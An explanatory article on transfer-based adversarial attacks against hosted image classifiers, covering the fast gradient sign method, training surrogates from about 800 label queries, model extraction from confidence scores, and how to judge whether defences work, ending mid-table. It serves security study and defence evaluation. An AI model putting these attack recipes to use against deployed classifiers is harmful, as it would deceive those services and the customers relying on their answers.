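# Do the defences of hosted machine-learning models resist transferred adversarial examples?

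## Transfer attacks on hosted models: the basic ideas

A hosted model is a machine-learning model that a provider runs on its own computers. Customers use it through an API, an interface that takes an input over the internet and sends back an answer. Outsiders can see the answers but not the parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Commercial image-recognition services work this way, as do multimodal assistants that accept pictures along with text.

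An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a model misreads it but a person would not. Finding the right change is easiest with a full view of the model's inner workings, but keeping those secret is a weak defence because different models tend to make the same mistakes on the same altered inputs. An attacker can therefore prepare an image on a model they have and use it against one they cannot inspect, which is called a transfer attack. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this method to fool classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. Researchers have since been looking for ways providers can defend against it.

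### What a hosted classifier returns

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. The model uses these values to compute a score for each possible class, often scaled into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest score is the model's label for the image. A provider can return the label alone, or several labels with their scores.

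An attacker can learn more from an API that returns scores than from one that returns only labels. If the score for "stop sign" drops from 0.91 to 0.84 after a small change to the image, the attacker knows that the change helped. If the API returns only "stop sign" both times, the attacker learns almost nothing. MetaMind's service returned only labels.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

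Transfer has been part of research on adversarial examples from the beginning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data.

The usual measure of "slightly" is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the most that any one pixel value may change, as a fraction of the full pixel range. Ordinary digital images store each value as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 4/255 allows a change of up to four levels in either direction. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all 150,528 values at once by up to ε each.

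A perturbation of the same size ε can be invisible on one kind of image and obvious on another. A common setting for photographs is 16/255, about 0.06. Experiments on handwritten digits often use 0.25 or 0.3, which would badly distort a photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defend using a larger ε for digits because nearly every pixel in those images is either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digit.

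An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer, while a targeted attack tries to cause a specific wrong answer chosen in advance, which is harder. The target is the model the attacker wants to fool. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that have the intended effect on the target, though papers differ in which examples they count.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues also supplied the simplest recipe for making an adversarial example, the fast gradient sign method. It uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for the correct label. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. The attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

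x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Here x is the original image and x* the adversarial one. The gradient ∇ₓ loss has one entry per pixel value, which gives how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The method uses only the sign of each entry, so the attacker brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, whichever would raise the loss. One pass through the network computes the whole gradient. With ε at 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple digit classifier to 99.9%.

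Later attacks mostly build on this. The iterative version takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and limits the total change to each pixel to ε.

### White-box, query-based and transfer attacks

The method requires a gradient, which a hosted model does not expose. The attacker's options therefore depend on what they can get from the target.

- A white-box attack needs everything: the target's parameters, and with them its gradients.
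- A query-based attack needs only the target's answers, but a great many of them. The attacker submits an image, alters it, submits it again and keeps the changes that help. Some versions rely on scores; others make do with labels, usually at a higher cost in queries.
- A transfer attack needs nothing from the target while the attacker is making the adversarial example. All the work takes place on a surrogate, a model the attacker holds (the 2016 papers say "substitute"), and the target sees only the result.

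Query-based and transfer attacks are both black-box attacks, meaning that the attacker has no access to the target's parameters or gradients.

An attacker can get a surrogate without contacting the target, either by taking a public model that does a similar job or by training one on similar data. Alternatively, the attacker can send the target a set of images, record the labels it returns, and train a surrogate on those pairs. This requires queries only to build the surrogate, after which the attacker can make any number of adversarial examples offline. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, needed only 800 queries for each surrogate trained this way. A provider may be able to obstruct this second method by limiting queries, but it can do little about an attacker who downloads a public model.

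### A worked example

An example with four inputs shows why a step computed on one model can affect another. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and answers "stop sign" if the score is positive. The attacker's surrogate has the weights (2, −1, 3, 1). The target, which the attacker cannot inspect, has the weights (1, −2, 2, −0.5), and its score for one picture of a stop sign is 1.2.

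In a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights. To lower the score and so raise the loss, the attacker moves each input feature by ε against the sign of its weight in the surrogate.

| Input | Surrogate's weight | Step | Target's weight | Change in the target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −ε | 1 | −1ε |
| 2 | −1 | +ε | −2 | −2ε |
| 3 | 3 | −ε | 2 | −2ε |
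| 4 | 1 | −ε | −0.5 | +0.5ε |
| Total | | | | −4.5ε |

Three of the four moves lower the score, but the fourth raises it because the last weight has opposite signs in the two models. An attacker who knew the target's weights would have made all four moves in the right direction and lowered the score by 5.5ε, the most possible within the budget. With ε = 0.3, the transferred step lowers the score by 1.35, from 1.2 to −0.15, which flips the answer.

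A white-box attack on this picture needs a budget just above 0.22. The transfer attack, made without knowing the target's weights, needs one just above 0.27, which is a surprisingly small increase. Random noise would work far worse, because its upward and downward effects on the score cancel on average.

Models that take real images are harder to defend because each image has many values. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, an attacker who can change each input by at most ε can move the score by up to εmn. That maximum grows with n even when ε stays fixed, so in an image with 150,528 values, changes too small to notice can add up to a large shift in the score.

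### Aligned gradients

The attack in the example transferred because the surrogate's weights had the same signs as the target's most important weights. More generally, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, an attack transfers when the step has a positive dot product with the gradient of the target's loss and ε is large enough. The surrogate therefore doesn't need to be a copy of the target.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this into a measure. They treated the loss as locally linear and limited the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation rather than the change per pixel. The rise in the target's loss under a transfer attack is then approximately

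ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. When the surrogate is identical to the target the cosine is 1, and the formula gives the white-box result. So the cosine is the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the transfer. In the worked example it is about 0.81, close to the ratio of 4.5 to 5.5.

They tested this on several kinds of classifier, with tasks that included telling handwritten 8s from 9s. The surrogate and target were trained on separate images, and the attacks used no queries. The more closely the two models' gradients aligned, the closer a transfer attack came to the white-box one. Targets trained to compute smoother functions had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. Smoother surrogates also produced better attacks, and surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did nearly as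 well as those trained on all of it. These were small, two-class problems, but the ten-digit experiments in *Practical Black-Box Attacks* are consistent with these results. In those experiments, the signs of the surrogate's and the target's gradients agreed far more often than chance, mostly on the central pixels where the digit is.

Real networks are not linear, and here the simple picture frays. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks bend more along the fast-gradient direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption of local linearity. A large benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, shows the practical effect. With ε at 16/255 and ResNet-50, a widely used image network, as the surrogate, they measured these success rates:

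| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterative version | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| GRA, a later gradient-based attack | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

On a linear model, one step is already optimal, so repeating it gains nothing. On ResNet-50, repeating the step doubles the success rate, but the resulting adversarial examples transfer less well than those made with a single step. The extra steps probably exploit quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, but ViT is a vision transformer with a quite different architecture, and every attack in the table is much less effective when transferred to it. Adversarial examples do transfer, but how well they do so varies greatly with the attack and the pair of models.

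### Shared features

Alignment explains how an attack transfers, but not why independently trained models should be aligned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the best-known answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a pattern in the data a useful feature if it correlates with the correct label, and a non-robust one if a perturbation within the budget can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training rewards a model for using whatever predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. Two models trained on similar data will therefore learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that alters those features will mislead both.

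In their central experiment, they took small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, and perturbed each until a trained network gave a chosen wrong answer. They then relabelled each picture with that wrong answer, so to a person the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. A new network trained only on this set still got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7% when each class always took the label of one fixed other class. Guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. The 43.7% result is stronger evidence of this, because in that version everything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong label.

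The evidence linking non-robust features to transfer is weaker. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on such a dataset, made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. This is what we would expect if the architectures learn shared features, but five is a small sample. Non-robust features also do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial perturbations that do not exploit these features. Those perturbations do not transfer, so they pose little threat to a hosted model.

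Other researchers have looked inside the network for the source of this shared fragility, and one candidate is superposition. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and a change along one disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this is at least one cause of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested how superposition affects transfer in toy networks. Networks trained on data without correlations arranged their concepts differently, and attacks transferred between them 5% of the time. When strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, attacks transferred 98% of the time. The researchers claim only that superposition is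 sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and their work on realistic image classifiers examined the structure of attacks, not transfer.

These accounts all trace transfer to something the two models share, usually through their data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) similarly reports that success in practice depended on the relation between the two detectors, such as a shared backbone (the main body of the network) or shared pretraining, and not on the attack or the target alone. A provider that builds its service on a public pretrained network may therefore give attackers a good surrogate.

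### What a defence has to change

The formula from Demontis and colleagues implies that a defence can reduce transfer in two ways. It can make the target's gradients less aligned with those of the surrogates an attacker can get, or it can make the target less sensitive to the directions the models share.

Breaking the alignment can stop a transferred attack without making the target more robust. If the target in the example had weights (1, −1, 2, −4), the transferred step would not change its score, because the effects would cancel exactly. Yet an attacker who knew those weights, or found a surrogate with the same signs, could lower the score by 8ε, which is more than before. The protection therefore lasts only until an attacker finds a better surrogate. Breaking the alignment is also hard, because the alignment comes from patterns that help the model do its task. Gradient masking makes a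 model's gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the underlying errors in place, and it may not provide even this limited protection.

Lower sensitivity makes a model more robust, as long as the score does not shrink along with it. Halving every weight and the constant in the example would halve the drop in the score, but it would also halve the original score of 1.2, so the same ε would still flip the answer. If the transferred step lowered the target's score by only 3ε and the score still started at 1.2, an ε of 0.3 would reduce the score to 0.3 and the answer would not change.

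The two aims can also conflict. Adversarial training, which trains a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples, is meant to lower sensitivity. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that classifiers trained for robustness remain sensitive in similar regions of the input, even when their architectures differ, and that simple attacks transfer more readily among them than between them and ordinary models. An attacker who suspects such a defence therefore has good reason to use a surrogate trained for robustness too.

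## How to tell whether a defence was present and whether it worked

A transferred image that fools a hosted model does not show that a defence failed, because the service may not have had one. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes an API as three steps: preprocessing the input, running the network and postprocessing the output. An outside client does not know exactly what happens in each step. The provider could put a defence in any of them, and a routine operation such as resizing might also weaken a perturbation, even if nobody intended it as a defence.

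### Evidence about deployed defences

Discussions of deployed defences often fail to distinguish four situations: the provider documents a defence, outsiders infer one from the service's behaviour, researchers rebuild one on their own model, or nobody outside knows what defence, if any, the service has.

If a provider's documentation describes a defence in the version attacked, a successful attack shows that the defence did not stop that attack. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the documentation matches that version. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that providers update many closed models silently. Their paper is about language models, but an image service can change in the same way.

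A model's behaviour is uncertain evidence that it has a defence. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) showed that a sequence of queries can expose hidden attributes of a model, such as its architecture. *DREAM* (2024) reports that this is much harder when the training data are unknown, as they usually are for a commercial service. Different mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour. If a service keeps classifying slightly altered images correctly, the cause could be adversarial training, a denoiser or an unusual architecture. So when an attack succeeds against a service that was inferred to have a defence, either the defence failed or the service never had one.

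A service's behaviour can also suggest that a defence is absent or ineffective. According to *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017), adding noise could always make the API return irrelevant labels. Google was therefore probably not removing noise effectively at the time, but it might have had other defences.

Researchers who rebuild a defence on a local model can switch it on and off and test it on thousands of images. A successful attack shows that this version failed under those conditions, but not that any provider uses the defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* provides this kind of evidence, since all its experiments ran offline on public research models.

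Results are easiest to misread when a provider does not disclose its defences. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 transfer attacks and a simpler baseline on Google Cloud Vision. It lists the service among 11 "representative defenses" but does not identify any defence inside it. The attacks changed the service's top label for between 55% and 94% of images. These rates do not show that a particular defence, such as adversarial training or preprocessing, failed. They also do not show that Google had no defence, because the rates might have been higher without one.

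The success rates are also imprecise. Most of the attacks succeeded between 55% and 70% of the time, but each was tested on only 100 images, so many of the differences between attacks could be due to chance. Any change in the top label counted as a success, even if the new label was also correct.

A failed attack on a service that doesn't disclose its defences is no easier to interpret, since the attacker may have had a poor surrogate. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe a similar problem with language models. Some proprietary models became resistant to known transfer attacks after an update, and outsiders could not tell whether the provider had made the model itself more robust.

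A service whose own defences are undisclosed can still be used to test a defence that researchers add themselves. *PuriDefense* (2024) placed a purifier in front of Google Cloud Vision and ran a query-based attack on a picture of a dog. Without the purifier, the attack found an adversarial image that looked almost identical to the original, but with the purifier it found none. The paper calls the service without the purifier "unprotected", but Google's own defences, if it had any, were present in both tests, so the comparison isolates the effect of the purifier. However, a single picture is very little evidence.

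### What it means for a defence to resist

A claim that a defence resists transfer attacks needs answers to four questions:

1. How far does the attack success rate fall compared with the same model undefended?
2. At what perturbation budget ε?
3. Was the attack defence-blind, or did the attacker know what kind of defence was in place?
4. How much clean accuracy did the defence cost?

The comparison with an undefended model matters because some models are hard to attack even without a defence. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used the same 5,000 images to attack two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, so a difference in architecture could not explain the result. Usually only the provider of a hosted model can make this comparison.

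The perturbation budget matters because a defence may work at 4/255 and fail at 16/255. Zhao and colleagues attacked PubDef, a model trained to resist transfer attacks, at 16/255, whereas its developers had used 4/255. Zhao and colleagues warn that the two sets of success rates are not directly comparable.

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on what the attacker knew about it. Djilani and colleagues cite a study in which preprocessing made ordinary black-box attacks seven times less effective, but attacks designed to get around the preprocessing easily overcame it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that most proposed defences soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 published defences that later researchers broke by adapting their attacks. Security engineers generally assume that an attacker knows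 how a system works (Kerckhoffs's principle), because a secret design stops protecting anyone once it leaks.

Attacks described as "black-box" can differ in what the attacker knew. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 such attacks and sorted them by whether the attacker could query the target interactively, what the API returned, and how much relevant data the attacker had to start with. Some papers had claimed that their attacks beat older ones after giving the older ones less information.

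Clean accuracy matters too, because a classifier that answered "dog" to every picture would never change its answer under attack but would be useless. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports each defence's accuracy as a difference from the undefended network, both with and without an attack. In one test on CIFAR-10, a defence called BUZz-8 raised accuracy under a fast gradient sign attack by 50 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 17. Another, BaRT-10, lowered clean accuracy by 44 points and was also slightly less accurate than the undefended network under the attack.

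### Counting successes

The most common formula for the attack success rate is

success rate = adversarial examples the target gets wrong ÷ all adversarial examples

This counts images that the target would have got wrong without any attack. Suppose a model misclassifies 20 of 100 clean images, and 45 of the same 100 after an attack. If the original 20 errors persist, the attack caused only 25 of the errors. The result then depends on the definition of success:

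| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, out of all images | 45/100 | 45% |
| Any change from the model's own earlier answer, out of all images | 25/100 | 25% |
| A correct answer turned wrong, out of those that were correct | 25/80 | 31% |

The last row measures the share of the model's correct answers that the attack changed, so 31% is the figure to use here. The middle row follows the definition in *RobustBlack*. It gives 25% only if the 20 wrong answers stay the same, and it would give 45% if the attack changed each of them to a different wrong answer.

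The two error rates alone do not determine the last row either, because an attack can accidentally correct some of the original errors. If it corrected all 20, all 45 errors under attack would be new, and the rate would be 45/80, or 56%. Researchers have to keep the results for each image to calculate the true rate.

Zhao and colleagues applied the common formula to 5,000 images that four ordinary networks all classified correctly. One adversarially trained network misclassified 22.2% of these images before any attack. The reported success rate against it for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative attack, was 22.1%. The attack therefore had essentially no effect on the network's overall accuracy, although the table appears to show that it succeeded more than a fifth of the time.

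*Shared Vulnerabilities* avoids this by testing only on images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. These images are probably easier to classify than average, so the attack success rates may understate how often an attack would work on a typical customer's images.

The same paper also adjusts for how robust the target is:

normalised transfer success = transfer success rate ÷ white-box success rate on the same target

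For example, adversarial examples made on one adversarially trained transformer fooled a second one 13.6% of the time, while a white-box attack on the second model succeeded 42.0% of the time. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a normalised rate of 0.32. Like the cosine in the formula from Demontis and colleagues, this number measures how well an attack transfers, not how safe the target is. A model with a 32% transfer rate and a 100% white-box rate would also score 0.32, even though transferred examples would fool it more than twice as often.

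### Image damage and shared weaknesses

Many benchmarks, including the one by Wang and colleagues, use untargeted attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities* argues that this can exaggerate transfer. A perturbation that large may damage the image enough to confuse many models, even if they share no particular weakness.

Its main test is therefore an untargeted attack at 4/255. It also recommends targeted attacks at 16/255, because general damage to the image is unlikely to make a model output one chosen label. The table gives average success rates on three undefended models, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. OPS, which transforms the input while making the perturbation, was the strongest of the specialised transfer attacks.

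| Test | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The paper considers the last test too strict for general use, since almost every attack scores zero.

The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% does not prove that most of the successes at 16/255 came from image damage. If models behave roughly linearly, the effect of a transferred step grows with ε, so real transfer should also weaken when the budget shrinks to a quarter. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size would test this more directly. The targeted result is better evidence of real transfer, because damage alone would be unlikely to produce the chosen label 11.7% of the time. Whatever their cause, a provider cannot dismiss the untargeted errors at 16/255, because its customers still get wrong answers.

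The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the budget. At a budget of 16/255, PGD's average success rate on ordinary models rose from 6.2% to 78.5% when the surrogate was an adversarially trained transformer instead of an ordinary ResNet-50. A test of a defence should therefore use more than one surrogate.

A transfer test can be weak even when the surrogate has the target's architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities* tried seven attacks between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one at 4/255. None succeeded more than 6.4% of the time in either direction. A researcher who attacked the defended network only from the ordinary one would get a reassuring result, but the attack would not have taken the defence into account.

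### Testing with a strong enough attack

Djilani and colleagues say that researchers have mostly tested black-box attacks on undefended or weakly defended models, often allowing large perturbations and using small networks. They propose limiting perturbations to 4/255 and choosing target models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. In their first tests, which used only undefended surrogates, one leading attack succeeded 87% of the time on an undefended model but only 2% against a defence from 2020. High published success rates are therefore a poor guide to how an attack would perform on a defended service. Attacks on defended models generally succeeded more often, however, when the researchers switched to robust surrogates.

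*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* similarly found unfair comparisons and too narrow a choice of surrogates and targets in earlier work. Zhao and colleagues offer three guidelines for better tests:

- **Plot the success rate against the number of iterations.** Attacks that accumulate gradients from earlier steps levelled off within ten iterations and sometimes got worse after that. The researchers gave other iterative attacks 50. A fixed number of iterations can therefore make some attacks look weaker than they are.
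- **Give similar attacks the same settings.** An attack called VT, using 20 altered copies of the image, beat an older one called DI using a single copy, by 68.6% to 65.4%. When both used 20 copies, DI won by 76.5% to 68.6%.
- **Measure visibility in several ways.** Attacks with the same ε produced very different-looking images. Those made by generative models were among the most successful, but people also judged them to have the worst visual quality.

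Zhao and colleagues advise anyone designing a defence to consider many kinds of attack, because a defence may work only against perturbations like those used to develop it. Suya and colleagues would compare attacks by running time instead of iterations, because real attackers care about what they can achieve in the time available.

Tests relevant to hosted models should also use image files. Wang and colleagues note that several studies evaluate adversarial examples with unrounded decimal pixel values, although an attacker would normally have to send a saved image. Rounding or compression could remove part of the perturbation, so they recommend saving each example as a PNG or JPG before testing it.

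Schwinn and colleagues describe two checks that can reveal a faulty evaluation. One is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attacker could then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so if the attack still fails, something is wrong with the test. The other is to confirm that attacks improve with more computing power. That check is less reliable for transfer attacks because extra iterations can weaken them.

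## The MetaMind, Amazon and Google models fooled in 2016

Two overlapping papers describe the attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google. In *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a classifier at MetaMind, a start-up that offered deep learning as an online service. They later expanded this paper into *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which adds the attacks on Amazon and Google. The second paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, describes those two attacks in more detail.

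Each service let customers upload labelled data and then trained a model on it automatically. Papernot and colleagues created all three targets this way in their own accounts, rather than using existing commercial products, and then attacked the models without being able to see inside them.

### The three targets

The data came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, and the task is to identify the digit. MetaMind spent about 36 hours training a deep neural network on 50,000 of these images and reported 94.97% accuracy on a tenth of the uploaded images, which it had held back. Amazon trained its model in a few minutes, and the model classified 92.17% of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly. Google reported about 92% accuracy on the same test images.

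The researchers had little control over the training. Amazon offered a few settings, which the researchers left at their defaults. Google asked only for the type of task and which column of the file held the labels.

For the attacks, the researchers chose to use only the top label for each image they submitted, although the services returned more. *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles* describes MetaMind's predictions as lists of probabilities, and Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, report that Amazon and Google gave high-precision confidence scores. An attack that needs only labels would also work on a service that hides its scores.

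Papernot and colleagues disclosed their attacks to all three providers. Since they had attacked only their own models, no other customer's model was affected.

### Training a surrogate from the target's labels

An attacker could train a surrogate by sending the target tens of thousands of digits and recording its answers. Papernot and colleagues wanted to use far fewer queries, so they started with about 100 images and let the surrogate help choose the rest:

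1. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
2. Train the surrogate on the images and labels.
3. Make a new image from each existing one by shifting its pixels in the direction to which the surrogate is most sensitive.
4. Add the new images to the set and start again.

The third step closely resembles the fast gradient sign method:

new image = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ s)

Here s is the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave to x, and λ is a fixed step of 0.1. The target's labels for the new images show how its answers change in the directions that most affect the surrogate's score. This helps the surrogate learn the target's boundaries between digits, even if the new images are not good digits.

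The set doubles in every round, from 100 images to 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Each image needs one query, so the query totals are the same. Papernot and colleagues later reduced the total by adding only 400 randomly chosen new images in each round after the third. Six rounds then took 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries. They also reversed the direction of the step every few rounds, which brought the surrogate's predictions closer to the target's.

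For MetaMind, the researchers started with 150 images from the MNIST test set, using 100 to train the surrogate and 50 to check it. The surrogate's accuracy on the test set rose from 24.86% to 81.20% over six rounds. They also trained a second surrogate without any MNIST images, starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, but it reached only 47.34%.

These surrogates classify digits poorly, but a surrogate only has to make errors in the same directions as the target. Making an accurate copy takes many more queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 108,200 queries per network to copy small neural networks from their labels alone with about 99% agreement.

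### Results on MetaMind

Papernot and colleagues made the adversarial examples from MNIST test images with a single fast gradient step. MetaMind misclassified them at these rates:

| Surrogate started from | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images | 13.64% | 14.86% | 50.28% | 73.67% | 84.24% |
| Hand-drawn digits | 6.81% | 21.27% | 74.10% | 81.62% | 83.08% |

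The paper's headline figure, 84.24%, is for the first surrogate at ε = 0.30. The hand-drawn surrogate did almost as well at the same ε, which suggests that an attacker does not need images from the target's own dataset.

However, the table probably makes the hand-drawn surrogate look better than it was. The paper's wording suggests that the rates are shares of the adversarial examples produced, and neither surrogate produced one for every test image. At ε = 0.25, the first surrogate produced 8,434 from 10,000 images and the hand-drawn one only 5,132. If the rates are shares of those totals, the first surrogate fooled MetaMind with about 6,200 images and the hand-drawn one with about 4,200.

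### Results on Amazon and Google

To attack the Amazon and Google models, Papernot and colleagues made an adversarial example from each of the 10,000 test images, with ε = 0.3. They tried two kinds of surrogate, a neural network and a much simpler logistic regression.

| Queries used to train the surrogate | Surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
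| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with the refinements | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000, with the refinements | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

The error rates usually quoted are 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, both after 800 queries. Papernot and colleagues concluded that Google's model was somewhat more robust, but the table only weakly supports this. With 6,400 queries and a neural network as the surrogate, Google's model made slightly more errors than Amazon's.

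These rates include images that the models would have misclassified without the attack, but excluding them makes little difference. Amazon's model misclassified 7.83% of the clean test images. Even if all those errors persisted, the attack reversed 95.9% of the model's correct answers. The same calculation for Google gives about 88%.

A model that could not read the digits and guessed at random would be wrong about 90% of the time, as would one that gave every image the same answer. Most of the misclassification rates in the table are higher than that, so the perturbations must have moved the models away from the correct digit rather than just making the digits unreadable.

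That argument does not apply to MetaMind, whose error rate at ε = 0.3 was below 90%. As ε grew, its model increasingly labelled every digit except 0 as a 4 or an 8. General damage to the images may explain some of those errors.

### A large perturbation on an easy task

A budget of 0.3 allows each pixel to change by up to 76 of the 255 steps between black and white. This is about 19 times the 4/255 that researchers now often use to test defences on photographs. A change this large is plainly visible on a black background, though the digit stays readable. *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles* nevertheless calls the perturbation indistinguishable to humans.

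The attack's famous success rates depend on a large budget. At ε = 0.05, still about three times 4/255, MetaMind misclassified at most 13.64% of the adversarial examples, compared with about 5% of clean images. This doesn't show that MetaMind's model was robust to small changes, since later attacks are stronger than a single gradient step.

The task was also very easy. Amazon's simple model classified 92% of the digits correctly, and a surrogate had only ten classes to learn. Papernot and colleagues found that surrogates need more queries when the inputs are larger or the target is more complex, so their figure of 800 queries should not be applied to a service that recognises thousands of kinds of object in photographs.

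### What protected the models

MetaMind did not reveal the architecture or parameters of its network. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Amazon and Google let customers query their models but not download them, and Google also did not say what kind of model it trained.

Amazon disclosed more about its model. When Papernot and colleagues looked for the reason their attack had worked so well, they found a page in Amazon's documentation stating that the service used multinomial logistic regression. *Learning Algorithm*, a page in Amazon Web Services' current documentation, confirms this. Such a model is linear, like the one in the worked example, but it computes a score for each of the ten digits and turns the scores into probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued that models this simple cannot learn to resist adversarial examples. Logistic regression was also the better surrogate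 for Amazon after 800 queries, probably because it matched the target's model type, although the advantage had disappeared by 6,400.

An attacker who used Amazon's confidence scores could have recovered the model's weights, because each score gives an equation in which only the weights and constants are unknown. A digits model with 64 inputs and ten classes has 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues copied such a model on Amazon exactly with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost about seven cents. An attacker could then run a white-box attack on the copy.

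Hiding the scores would have made copying a model much harder. In local tests using labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues needed as many as 65,000 queries to copy a digits model of this kind almost perfectly. But hiding the scores would not have stopped the transfer attack, which used only labels and needed just 800 of them, even though each image had 784 pixels.

The services also processed inputs and trained models in ways that might have accidentally affected robustness. Amazon's default settings included quantile binning, which replaces each numeric input with the range it falls in, so a change too small to move the input into another range has no effect. Papernot and colleagues kept the default settings, so their model probably used binning, but perturbations of 0.3 still fooled it. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Machine Learning Developer Guide* (2024) recommends binning for a different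 purpose, to help a linear model capture nonlinear relationships. It likewise presents regularisation, a penalty on large weights that the service applied by default, as a way to prevent overfitting.

MetaMind combined its network with an ensemble, a group of classifiers used together to choose a label. Papernot and colleagues mention this only as a possible reason for all the 4s and 8s, not as a defence.

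Neither paper reports a deliberate defence at any of the three services. In the expanded paper, Papernot and colleagues say that the APIs did not implement defensive distillation, one of the leading defences at the time, or give customers the tools to build it. Defensive distillation trains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier network so that small changes to an image affect its output less. Amazon's documentation supports their claim, since it describes ordinary logistic regression. They knew much less about how Google trained its models, so their statement about Google probably rests on what the API offered customers.

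These experiments therefore show that keeping a model's details secret did not protect it, but they are not evidence that the attack beat defences the three companies had deployed. The conclusion of the expanded paper can suggest otherwise, because it gives the success rates on Amazon and Google and says in the next sentence that the attack evades gradient masking. The evidence for that evasion comes from defended models that the researchers trained on their own computers. If MetaMind or Google had an undisclosed defence, it still let through more than 80% of the adversarial examples at ε = 0.3.

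### Adversarial training on Google's API

Papernot and colleagues tried to defend the Google model themselves. They added the adversarial examples from their attack to the MNIST training data and had Google's Prediction API train a new model on the enlarged set. They then attacked that model, using its labels to train a fresh neural-network surrogate without the later refinements.

| | Original Google model | Model trained with adversarial examples |
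|---|---|---|
| Errors on clean images | about 8% | 8.75% |
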